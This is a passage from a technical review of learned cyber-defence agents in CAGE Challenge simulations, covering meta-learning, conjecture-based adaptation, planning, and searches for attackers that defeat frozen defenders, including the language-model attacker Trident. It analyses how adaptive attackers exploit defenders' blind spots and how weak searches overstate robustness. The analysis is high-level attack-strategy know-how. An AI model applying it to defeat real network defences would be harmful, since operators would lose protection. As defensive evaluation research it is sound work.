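Ge and colleagues used the kind of policy in the worked example, with one threshold on a trust score that is updated by Bayes' rule as alerts arrive. In one experiment they varied the attacker's "stealthiness", the probability that an intruder still holds an account one step later if the defender does nothing. The chance that an intruder triggers an alert stayed at 90%, so the experiment tested persistence more than the ability to avoid detection.

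They trained on five distributions of attackers, each with a different average stealthiness, and tested on new samples from the same distribution. The table shows the average loss over 50 runs.

| Average stealthiness | With one inner update | Fixed threshold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 25.46 | 26.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 27.89 | 28.40 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 29.08 | 31.10 | 2.02 |
| 0.90 | 32.98 | 33.52 | 0.54 |
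| 0.95 | 34.15 | 34.23 | 0.08 |

The largest reduction is 6.5% and the others are about 2% or less. Judging by the reported spreads, only the smallest could easily be due to chance. The paper describes the fixed threshold both as the best on average and as the best for the average attacker. The second description would mean it is tuned to a single attacker of middling persistence. In either case, the fixed threshold never received an inner update, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the meta-learned start from the value of the update.

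Ge and colleagues also estimated a distribution of attackers from MITRE ATT&CK, using the number of techniques each known group employs as a proxy for stealthiness. Under this distribution, the adapted threshold lost 27.89 points, the fixed one lost 28.89, and a robust version trained for the worst-case distribution lost 32.11. Under the worst-case distribution, the robust version lost 32.48 points and the adapted one lost 33.75. The robust version therefore lost 4.2 points more than the adapted one under the estimated distribution and 1.3 points less under the worst case.

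The way the inner update is computed is a more serious limitation. Ge and colleagues calculated the gradient by simulating the new attacker at two nearby thresholds. The simulation requires the attacker's stealthiness as an input, which a defender would not know for an unknown attacker. A defender with an accurate simulation could also try many thresholds and keep the best one instead of taking a single gradient step.

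### Fine-tuning to a changed script

The CAGE Challenge 4 study introduced H-MARL, the design used by the public defender H-MARL Expert. A master policy decides whether to investigate or to recover machines, and a separate sub-policy for each task picks the action. One version is called H-MARL Meta, but "Meta" refers to its learned master policy, not to meta-learning.

The researchers trained the sub-policies against Aggressive Red, a version of the finite-state attacker that uses only fast scans. They then briefly fine-tuned the sub-policies against each of three other versions and fully trained a new master policy. The other versions were Stealthy Red, which uses only quiet scans; Impact Red, which runs Impact but never degrades services; and Default Red, which is the stock script.

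| Attacker | Loss after fine-tuning | Loss when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Default Red | 186.24 ± 81.28 | 181.62 ± 65.85 |
| Stealthy Red | 162.51 ± 57.97 | 184.76 ± 91.40 |
| Impact Red | 264.96 ± 81.53 | 278.78 ± 97.76 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over 100 episodes. The 22-point advantage against Stealthy Red is about twice its standard error, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The other two differences could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning probably reached similar scores with less training, although the new master policy still needed full training. These scores do not show how much fine-tuning improved on leaving the old defender unchanged. H-MARL Expert, which uses a fixed rule as its master policy, lost only 99.54 points to Stealthy Red.

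The researchers also found that some sub-policies needed to adapt more than others. The investigation sub-policy changed with the attacker, because each version of the attacker produces a different pattern of suspicious events. The recovery sub-policy relied on clear signs of compromise, such as malicious files, and could be reused against other attackers with little or no change. A defender that has to adapt quickly could therefore leave its recovery sub-policy as it is.

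### How far the evidence reaches

The direct evidence for meta-learned defenders comes from a system with four configurations and an account with two possible states. No published study appears to have compared a MAML or RL² defender with a specialist against a held-out attacker in a CAGE challenge. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also combines advance training with online adaptation, but it protects federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, rather than a network under intrusion.

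Both meta-learning studies also tested on attackers from within the range used in training. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that most meta-learning algorithms assume training and test tasks come from the same distribution, and that this is rarely true in practice. For a network defender, the assumption would mean that the attackers it faces after deployment resemble the simulated ones it trained against.

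In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained automated attackers on five versions of a network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Only the meta-learned attackers could update their weights during the test, and they recovered just part of their lost performance. Changing addresses is a different problem from changing the opponent, but the result is a reason for caution because it shows that meta-learning can fail to adapt fully even when the task stays logically the same.

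### The missing reward

The strongest objection to adapting after deployment is that a live network does not supply a reward. The simulator can calculate the penalty in CAGE Challenge 2 because it tracks which machines the attacker controls, information that a real defender lacks. Li and Zheng avoid the problem by assuming that the defender learns at the end of every step whether the attack succeeded. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP with a reward calculated from the simulator's full record of the network's true state.

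Training on a network of real machines does not remove the difficulty. FOE-Dreamer's reward penalises each successful compromise, escalation and theft, although the defender never observes those events directly. The testbed can supply the penalty because the experimenters run the attacker. Training took three days, enough time for about 520 consecutive attacks at 500 seconds per episode, and no organisation could let a real intruder repeat an attack that often.

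Some parts of a reward can be measured on a live network. In the tasks that Molina-Markham and colleagues designed, the reward can depend on whether machines report failed file transfers and whether a decoy network has captured an intruder's tool. But an intruder who avoids decoys and leaves services running would cause no penalty, so a defender that relied on these signals alone could learn to ignore the intruder.

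Even with a perfect reward, a defender needs repeated attacks to learn from. Suppose the defender in the worked example estimates its gradient against the stealthy attacker by trying thresholds of 0.39 and 0.41. The expected losses are 29.61 and 28.41, a difference of 1.2 points. If the loss varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 5 points, the defender needs about 310 pairs of attacks to bring the standard error down to a third of the gradient. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, it would need only about three pairs, but in the half of those attacks where it used 0.3, it would lose 36 points on average instead of 29.

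Exploration also disrupts users whenever the defender isolates or reboots a machine to learn what happens. Retraining in a simulator after the attack would avoid this disruption, but it would help only against later intrusions.

### Learning from observations and conjectures

A defender can learn something without a reward by predicting its next alerts and comparing them with the ones that arrive. It can compute the prediction error without knowing the network's true state, then use that error to update a model of the attacker or the memory of a recurrent network without changing the goals its designers set. Du and Kiekintveld refit their model of the network throughout training, but they did not test whether prediction errors alone could adapt a finished defender to a new attacker. If an attacker's action did not affect the alerts, it would produce no prediction error for the defender to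 learn from.

Conjectural online learning updates beliefs instead of weights. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) give each player a set of conjectures about how the network and the opponent behave, and assign each conjecture a probability. The player updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as observations arrive and recalculates its strategy. The method allows for the possibility that every conjecture is wrong.

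The defender can then make the same kind of mistake as with Sleepy-Meander, and more evidence may not correct it. Suppose the defender considers a slow attacker, which acts in 20% of steps, and a fast one, which acts in 60%. The real attacker acts in 35%, and for simplicity the defender sees every action. It starts with equal probabilities. After 20 steps with seven actions, the odds in favour of the slow attacker are

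(0.2/0.6)⁷ × (0.8/0.4)¹³ ≈ 3.7

which gives a probability of 79%. After 100 steps with 35 actions, it exceeds 99.8%. The defender has become almost certain of a false conjecture, but of the two available it is the one that fits the observations better.

A companion paper, *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024), proves that the conjectures become consistent, in a relaxed sense, with what the player observes, which does not mean that they become true. In an intrusion-response experiment with attacks that changed over time, its method converged faster than the reinforcement-learning baselines. Hammar and colleagues also report effective adaptation on a testbed, in work that forms part of *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. Neither the convergence result nor the adaptation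 result measures the transfer gap against an attacker that no conjecture describes.

### Planning during the attack

Both papers on conjectural online learning turn beliefs into actions through rollout, a form of planning at run time. For each available action, the defender simulates the next k steps under its current conjectures. It then chooses the action with the lowest value of

expected loss over the next k steps + estimated loss after that

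In the companion paper, a learned function supplies the second term, so the planner does not have to simulate the rest of the attack.

This answers much of the missing-reward objection, because the penalties come from the defender's own model. Suppose the defender would lose 5 points over the next few steps by leaving a compromised machine alone, and 1 point by using Restore. If its conjecture about the attacker implies a 30% chance that the machine is compromised, waiting has an expected penalty of 1.5 points, so Restore is better. If a revised conjecture lowers the chance to 15%, the expected penalty for waiting falls to 0.75 points, and the defender switches to waiting without receiving a reward or updating any weights.

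Planning suits CAGE Challenge 2 because Hammar, Dhir and Stadler's formal model separates the attacker's strategy from the rest of the network, so developers could replace the attacker without retraining a policy. They would still need a plausible replacement, and the planner would have to finish its simulations before the attacker's next move.

An attacker could also exploit the defender's adaptation. In the example with two conjectures, suppose the attacker acts in 20% of the first 100 steps and in 60% of later steps. On average, the defender would need about 88 more steps to consider the fast attacker as likely as the slow one. In that time the attacker takes about 53 actions, enough to scan, exploit and gain root on 17 machines if every action succeeds. Du and Kiekintveld exclude attackers that deliberately mislead a defender's learning, and did not test any that retrain against the finished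 defender.

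## Searching for attackers that defeat a finished defender

Hammar and Stadler's self-play experiments had difficulty with an adaptive attacker as early as 2020. Most tests since then have kept the attacker fixed, for good reason. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose changes to an emulated network and runs the same attack before and after each change. It excludes attackers that replan, so that any difference between the two runs comes from the change to the network.

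But a test with fixed attackers measures a defender's losses only to the attackers that somebody chose. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP, the graph-based defender for CAGE Challenge 4, against eight scripted attackers that Masukawa and colleagues had collected. KEEP lost between 99 and 206 points to them, and seven of the eight did less damage than the stock script, to which it lost 187. Six of the eight concentrate on one zone of the network, which probably explains why they do so little harm overall. KEEP lost 1,116 points to Wrecker, but a tester who had held out only the eight scripts would have concluded that it copes well with new attackers.

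### The worst loss and exploitability

Let π be a finished defender whose policy no longer changes, and let C be the set of all attackers the simulator allows. If L(π, c) is the average loss of π to attacker c, the worst loss is

W(π) = max over c in C of L(π, c)

The attacker that causes this loss is the best-response attacker. Finding it exactly is infeasible in a simulator as large as CAGE Challenge 4, so testers search for an approximation, usually by training an attacker against the frozen defender. Any attacker they find belongs to C, so the loss it causes is a lower bound on W(π). The largest loss in a fixed test set is also a lower bound, but it is obtained without searching for attackers that cause greater loss.

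The loss found by the search is a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. A high loss therefore proves that the defender has a weakness, but a low loss may mean either that the defender is robust or that the search was poor.

For a frozen defender that currently faces attacker c₀, exploitability (the attacker's gain from switching to a best response) is

W(π) − L(π, c₀)

Exploitability is a poor measure for ranking defenders, because a defender that already does badly against c₀ leaves the attacker little to gain, so its exploitability can be low. The worst loss is a better measure. Instead of L(π, c₀), game theorists often subtract the lowest worst loss that any defender could achieve, but that value is unknown for the CAGE challenges.

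An invented example shows how a weak search can make a poor defender look safe. The attacker has two settings, how it scans and when it strikes. The patchy defender stops watching for intruders after a long quiet period. Its losses are as follows:

| | Strikes early | Strikes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast scans | 20 | 12 |
| Quiet scans | 15 | 200 |

Suppose a search starts with fast scans and an early strike, changes one setting at a time, and keeps a change only if it does more damage. Against the patchy defender, the starting attack causes a loss of 20 points. Quiet scans alone lower the loss to 15 and a late strike alone lowers it to 12, so the search rejects both changes and reports a worst loss of 20. It never tries quiet scans with a late strike, which cause a loss of 200. The measured exploitability is therefore zero instead of 180, and the patchy defender appears to be 15 points better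 than the steady one, which loses 35 points in all four cases.

Trying all four combinations would find the weakness here, but a real simulator has far too many to try. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can get stuck in the same way if each step towards a better attack does less damage than the attack it already uses.

A search can also overstate the loss. Suppose ten attackers are equally damaging to KEEP and a tester runs each for 100 episodes. With the standard error of 6.3 points that Rice and colleagues measured against the stock script, the highest of the ten averages will be about 10 points too high. With the standard error of 32.4 points under Wrecker, it will be about 50 points too high. The tester can remove this bias by running the chosen attacker again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new score.

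### How Trident searches

The largest published search against learned defenders is Trident, which Masukawa and colleagues released in August 2026. Its attacker uses three language models. The first summarises the log of an earlier attack, the second plans a new strategy, and the third turns the plan into a program. Only the planner, a small model with 7 billion parameters, learns. It receives a single reward after the program has run for a whole episode, so it does not choose individual actions during the attack.

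The researchers froze each defender's policy and trained a separate planner against it. Each CAGE Challenge 4 planner trained on about 1.2 million simulated steps. They then tested the resulting attackers in three runs, each with 500 episodes of 500 steps.

Trident searches only part of what an attacker could do. In CAGE Challenge 4, the generated program changes how the stock script interprets its observations and chooses machines and actions, but the script still carries out the attack. In CyberWheel, the program only chooses targets. Trident can therefore find new strategies but no new techniques. It penalises programs that try to read information the simulator hides from the attacker, such as which machines are decoys, so its results do not depend on such cheating.

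The planner's reward comes from events in the attacker's own log, such as gaining root access, rather than from the defender's score. A higher reward for the attacker therefore does not necessarily mean a lower score for the defender. In CAGE Challenge 4 the two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.87 to −0.94). But in a version of CyberWheel with no penalty for attacking decoys, the attacker's and defender's rewards rose together. The attacker had learned to collect rewards from decoys while the defender collected rewards for luring it there, so more training of that kind would have made the defender look even better.

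### What the search found

The table shows average losses in CAGE Challenge 4. GNN is a copy of KEEP that Masukawa and colleagues retrained. HMARL3 corresponds to H-MARL Expert, HMARL4 is another version of the same design, and MARL is a simpler team of defenders that each learn from their own observations. The PPO attacker learned to choose each action separately. The untrained planner is Trident's language model before training, given the same prompts and logs.

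| Defender | Stock script | PPO attacker | Untrained planner | Trident | Increase from stock to Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 202.34 | 311.11 | 498.74 | 2,083.68 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | 132.63 | 271.88 | 598.09 | 849.85 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | 940.87 | 314.52 | 1,701.01 | 2,241.72 | 138% |
| MARL | 171.09 | 262.13 | 435.84 | 1,716.73 | 903% |

The paper's headline figure, a 628% degradation, is the average of the four percentages in the last column, so it gives most weight to defenders that started with small losses. Total losses rose by 376%, from 1,447 to 6,892 points.

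The defenders rank in the same order against Trident as against the stock script, but the gaps between their scores change. HMARL4 lost 4.6 times as many points as GNN against the stock script, but only 8% more against Trident. That 8% is 158 points, which is similar to the standard deviation between runs (195 points for HMARL4 and 111 for GNN). Someone choosing between the two on their stock scores would have overestimated GNN's advantage against the stronger attackers.

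Training accounted for much of the damage. The untrained planner raised losses by an average of 183%, but that average leaves out the runs in which its programs failed. Trident's scores include such failures, so the comparison understates the difference training made. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, raised losses by only 49% without training. This is weak evidence of what larger models can do, because the researchers had developed their prompts around the small model and GPT-4o is now old.

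CyberWheel's reward is usually positive, and a lower number is worse for the defender. The defender earned 4,574.59 points against the default script and 35.70 against Trident, a fall of more than 99%. Much of the defender's reward in this test comes from luring the attacker onto decoys, and Trident's attacker learned to give up on machines where its attacks kept failing. The fall therefore shows that the decoys stopped working, but not how many real servers the attacker disrupted, because the defender would also lose most of its reward against an attacker that avoided the decoys and did little else.

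### The search that failed

The PPO attacker illustrates the danger of a weak search. It trained for 4 million simulated steps, more than three times as many as Trident did in CAGE Challenge 4, but raised losses by only 36% on average. Against HMARL4, it did about a third as much damage as the stock script.

A best response does at least as much damage as any script the attacker could have copied. The PPO attacker kept the stock script's record of each machine and could choose among the same kinds of action, so it should have been able to come close to that script's results. Its low score against HMARL4 is therefore a failure of the search, not evidence of a strong defender. A tester who used only this attacker would have measured losses of 315 points for HMARL4 and 311 for GNN, and missed the large difference that testing with the stock script had already shown.

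One possible reason is that the PPO attacker could choose invalid combinations of action and machine. The program replaced these with Sleep and a small penalty, so the attacker had to learn which choices were valid as well as which were useful. Another possible reason is that some actions in CAGE Challenge 4 last several steps. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards new orders from an attacker that is still busy with an action, as it does for a busy defender. The stock script waits until it is free, and a learned attacker that did not wait would waste many of its choices. Nobody has measured whether either problem explains the result.

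The order was reversed in CyberWheel, where the PPO attacker reduced the defender's reward to −66.35, compared with 35.70 under Trident. Because neither method was always stronger, a tester who wants the best available lower bound has to run both, include every known script, and keep the most damaging attacker for each defender.

Trident did not find a best response either. In one check, Masukawa and colleagues removed the step in which the third language model repairs faulty programs, and trained three attackers against HMARL3.

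| Version of Trident | First run | Second run | Third run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repairs | 843.43 | 856.35 | 849.76 | 849.85 |
| Without repairs | 646.04 | 1,358.14 | 741.14 | 915.11 |

The researchers prefer the version with repairs because its results are consistent, and they treat the second run without repairs as an outlier. That is reasonable for choosing a reliable training method, but the outlier is the most informative run in the table for finding the worst loss. If its score is confirmed on new episodes, the worst loss of HMARL3 is at least 1,358 points, 60% more than the headline result. The three runs with repairs agreed closely, which could easily have given the impression that the search could find no larger loss.

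### Are the defenders brittle or the attackers strong?

Masukawa and colleagues conclude that defenders trained against fixed scripts have systematic blind spots. Their results show that these defenders can lose far more than their published scores suggest. It is harder to say whether this makes the defenders brittle, because Trident's attackers were probably stronger than the stock script as well as unfamiliar.

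Rice and colleagues set Wrecker's probabilities by hand, without a search or a language model. H-MARL Expert lost 843 points to Wrecker in their main test and 883 on average over six repeats, about the same as the 850 it lost to an attacker trained specifically against it. A general-purpose attacker that reaches root quickly and keeps doing damage is therefore enough to cause a loss this large, and Trident need not have found a weakness peculiar to H-MARL Expert.

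The result for GNN is more suggestive, since its loss of 2,084 points is nearly twice what the released version of KEEP lost to Wrecker. But GNN is a retrained copy, and Rice and colleagues found that the copy in Trident's public code has a larger network than the paper describes and was trained with different settings. It is unclear whether that copy produced the published scores. It performed about as well as the released KEEP against the stock script, but two networks that score the same against one attacker can score very differently against another.

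The study does not report how much damage Trident's attackers do on an undefended network. In tests by Rice and colleagues, the stock script causes a loss of 6,593 points when there is no defence. If Trident's attackers would cause at least as much, the share of that damage that remains with a defender in place is at most 32% for GNN, 13% for HMARL3, 34% for HMARL4 and 26% for MARL. On that assumption, each defender prevented at least about two-thirds of the damage from an attacker trained to beat it. The assumption is plausible but untested, and it could be wrong because an attacker fitted to one defender's behaviour might be inefficient when there is no defender.

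### What a retrained specialist would add

None of the CAGE Challenge 4 defenders trained against Trident's attackers, so the transfer gap is unknown. GNN lost 2,084 points to Trident, 1,881 more than it lost to the stock script. If a specialist trained on the same Trident attacker lost 1,800 points to it, the transfer gap would be only 284, and most of the increase would be due to the attacker's strength. If the specialist lost 400 points, the gap would be 1,684, and most of the increase would be avoidable.

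Rice and colleagues trained the released KEEP further against Wrecker, using three training seeds. Averaged over three evaluations each, the resulting defenders recovered 26, 72 and 109 points. Wrecker had added 928 points to KEEP's loss, so further training recovered at most about 12% of the increase. This could mean that Wrecker is hard to stop, or that the training procedure cannot easily change a policy already adapted to another attacker. In the second case, a specialist trained from scratch might do better.

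In CAGE Challenge 2, by contrast, Potteiger and colleagues retrained their version of KEEP and removed at least 92% of the loss to learned attackers that used new techniques. Those attackers had exploited a weakness that retraining could fix. Trident's attackers could be exploiting weaknesses that retraining can fix or ones that it can't, and which kind they exploit may differ from one defender to the next.

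A good result against the attacker it trained on would not show that the specialist is safe, because that attacker was fitted to the old defender. The tester would have to freeze the specialist and train a new attacker against it with the same method and budget. If the specialist loses 400 points to the old attacker but 2,000 to the new one, retraining has moved the weakness instead of removing it. If it loses 500 to the new one, retraining has cut the worst loss the search can find by about three-quarters.

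The published table pairs each of Trident's attackers only with the defender it trained against. Running every attacker against all four defenders would need no further training and would show which attackers are strong in general. Such attackers would do similar damage to all four, whereas an attacker that had found something specific to its own opponent would do great damage to that defender and little to the others.

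### Other language-model attackers

Rice and colleagues describe another recent test of this kind, posted by Shaikh and colleagues in September 2026, in which language-model attackers faced an H-MARL defender in CAGE Challenge 4. Shaikh and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each of six attacker configurations and reported how often the attackers disrupted or compromised the network and how often the defender detected them. These measures do not use the simulator's reward, so they avoid the problem of penalties for Restore actions that never run, but the results can't be compared directly with Trident's losses. Shaikh and colleagues do not identify the version of H-MARL they used or report how much the results varied.

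All of these tests on CAGE Challenge 4 took place in simulation. Trident's prompts, log readers and rewards depend on the simulator, and Masukawa and colleagues say that moving Trident to another simulator would require manual changes. A search inside a simulator can exploit faults in the simulator as well as in the defender. Even a perfect search would find the defender's worst loss only among attackers that the simulator can represent.
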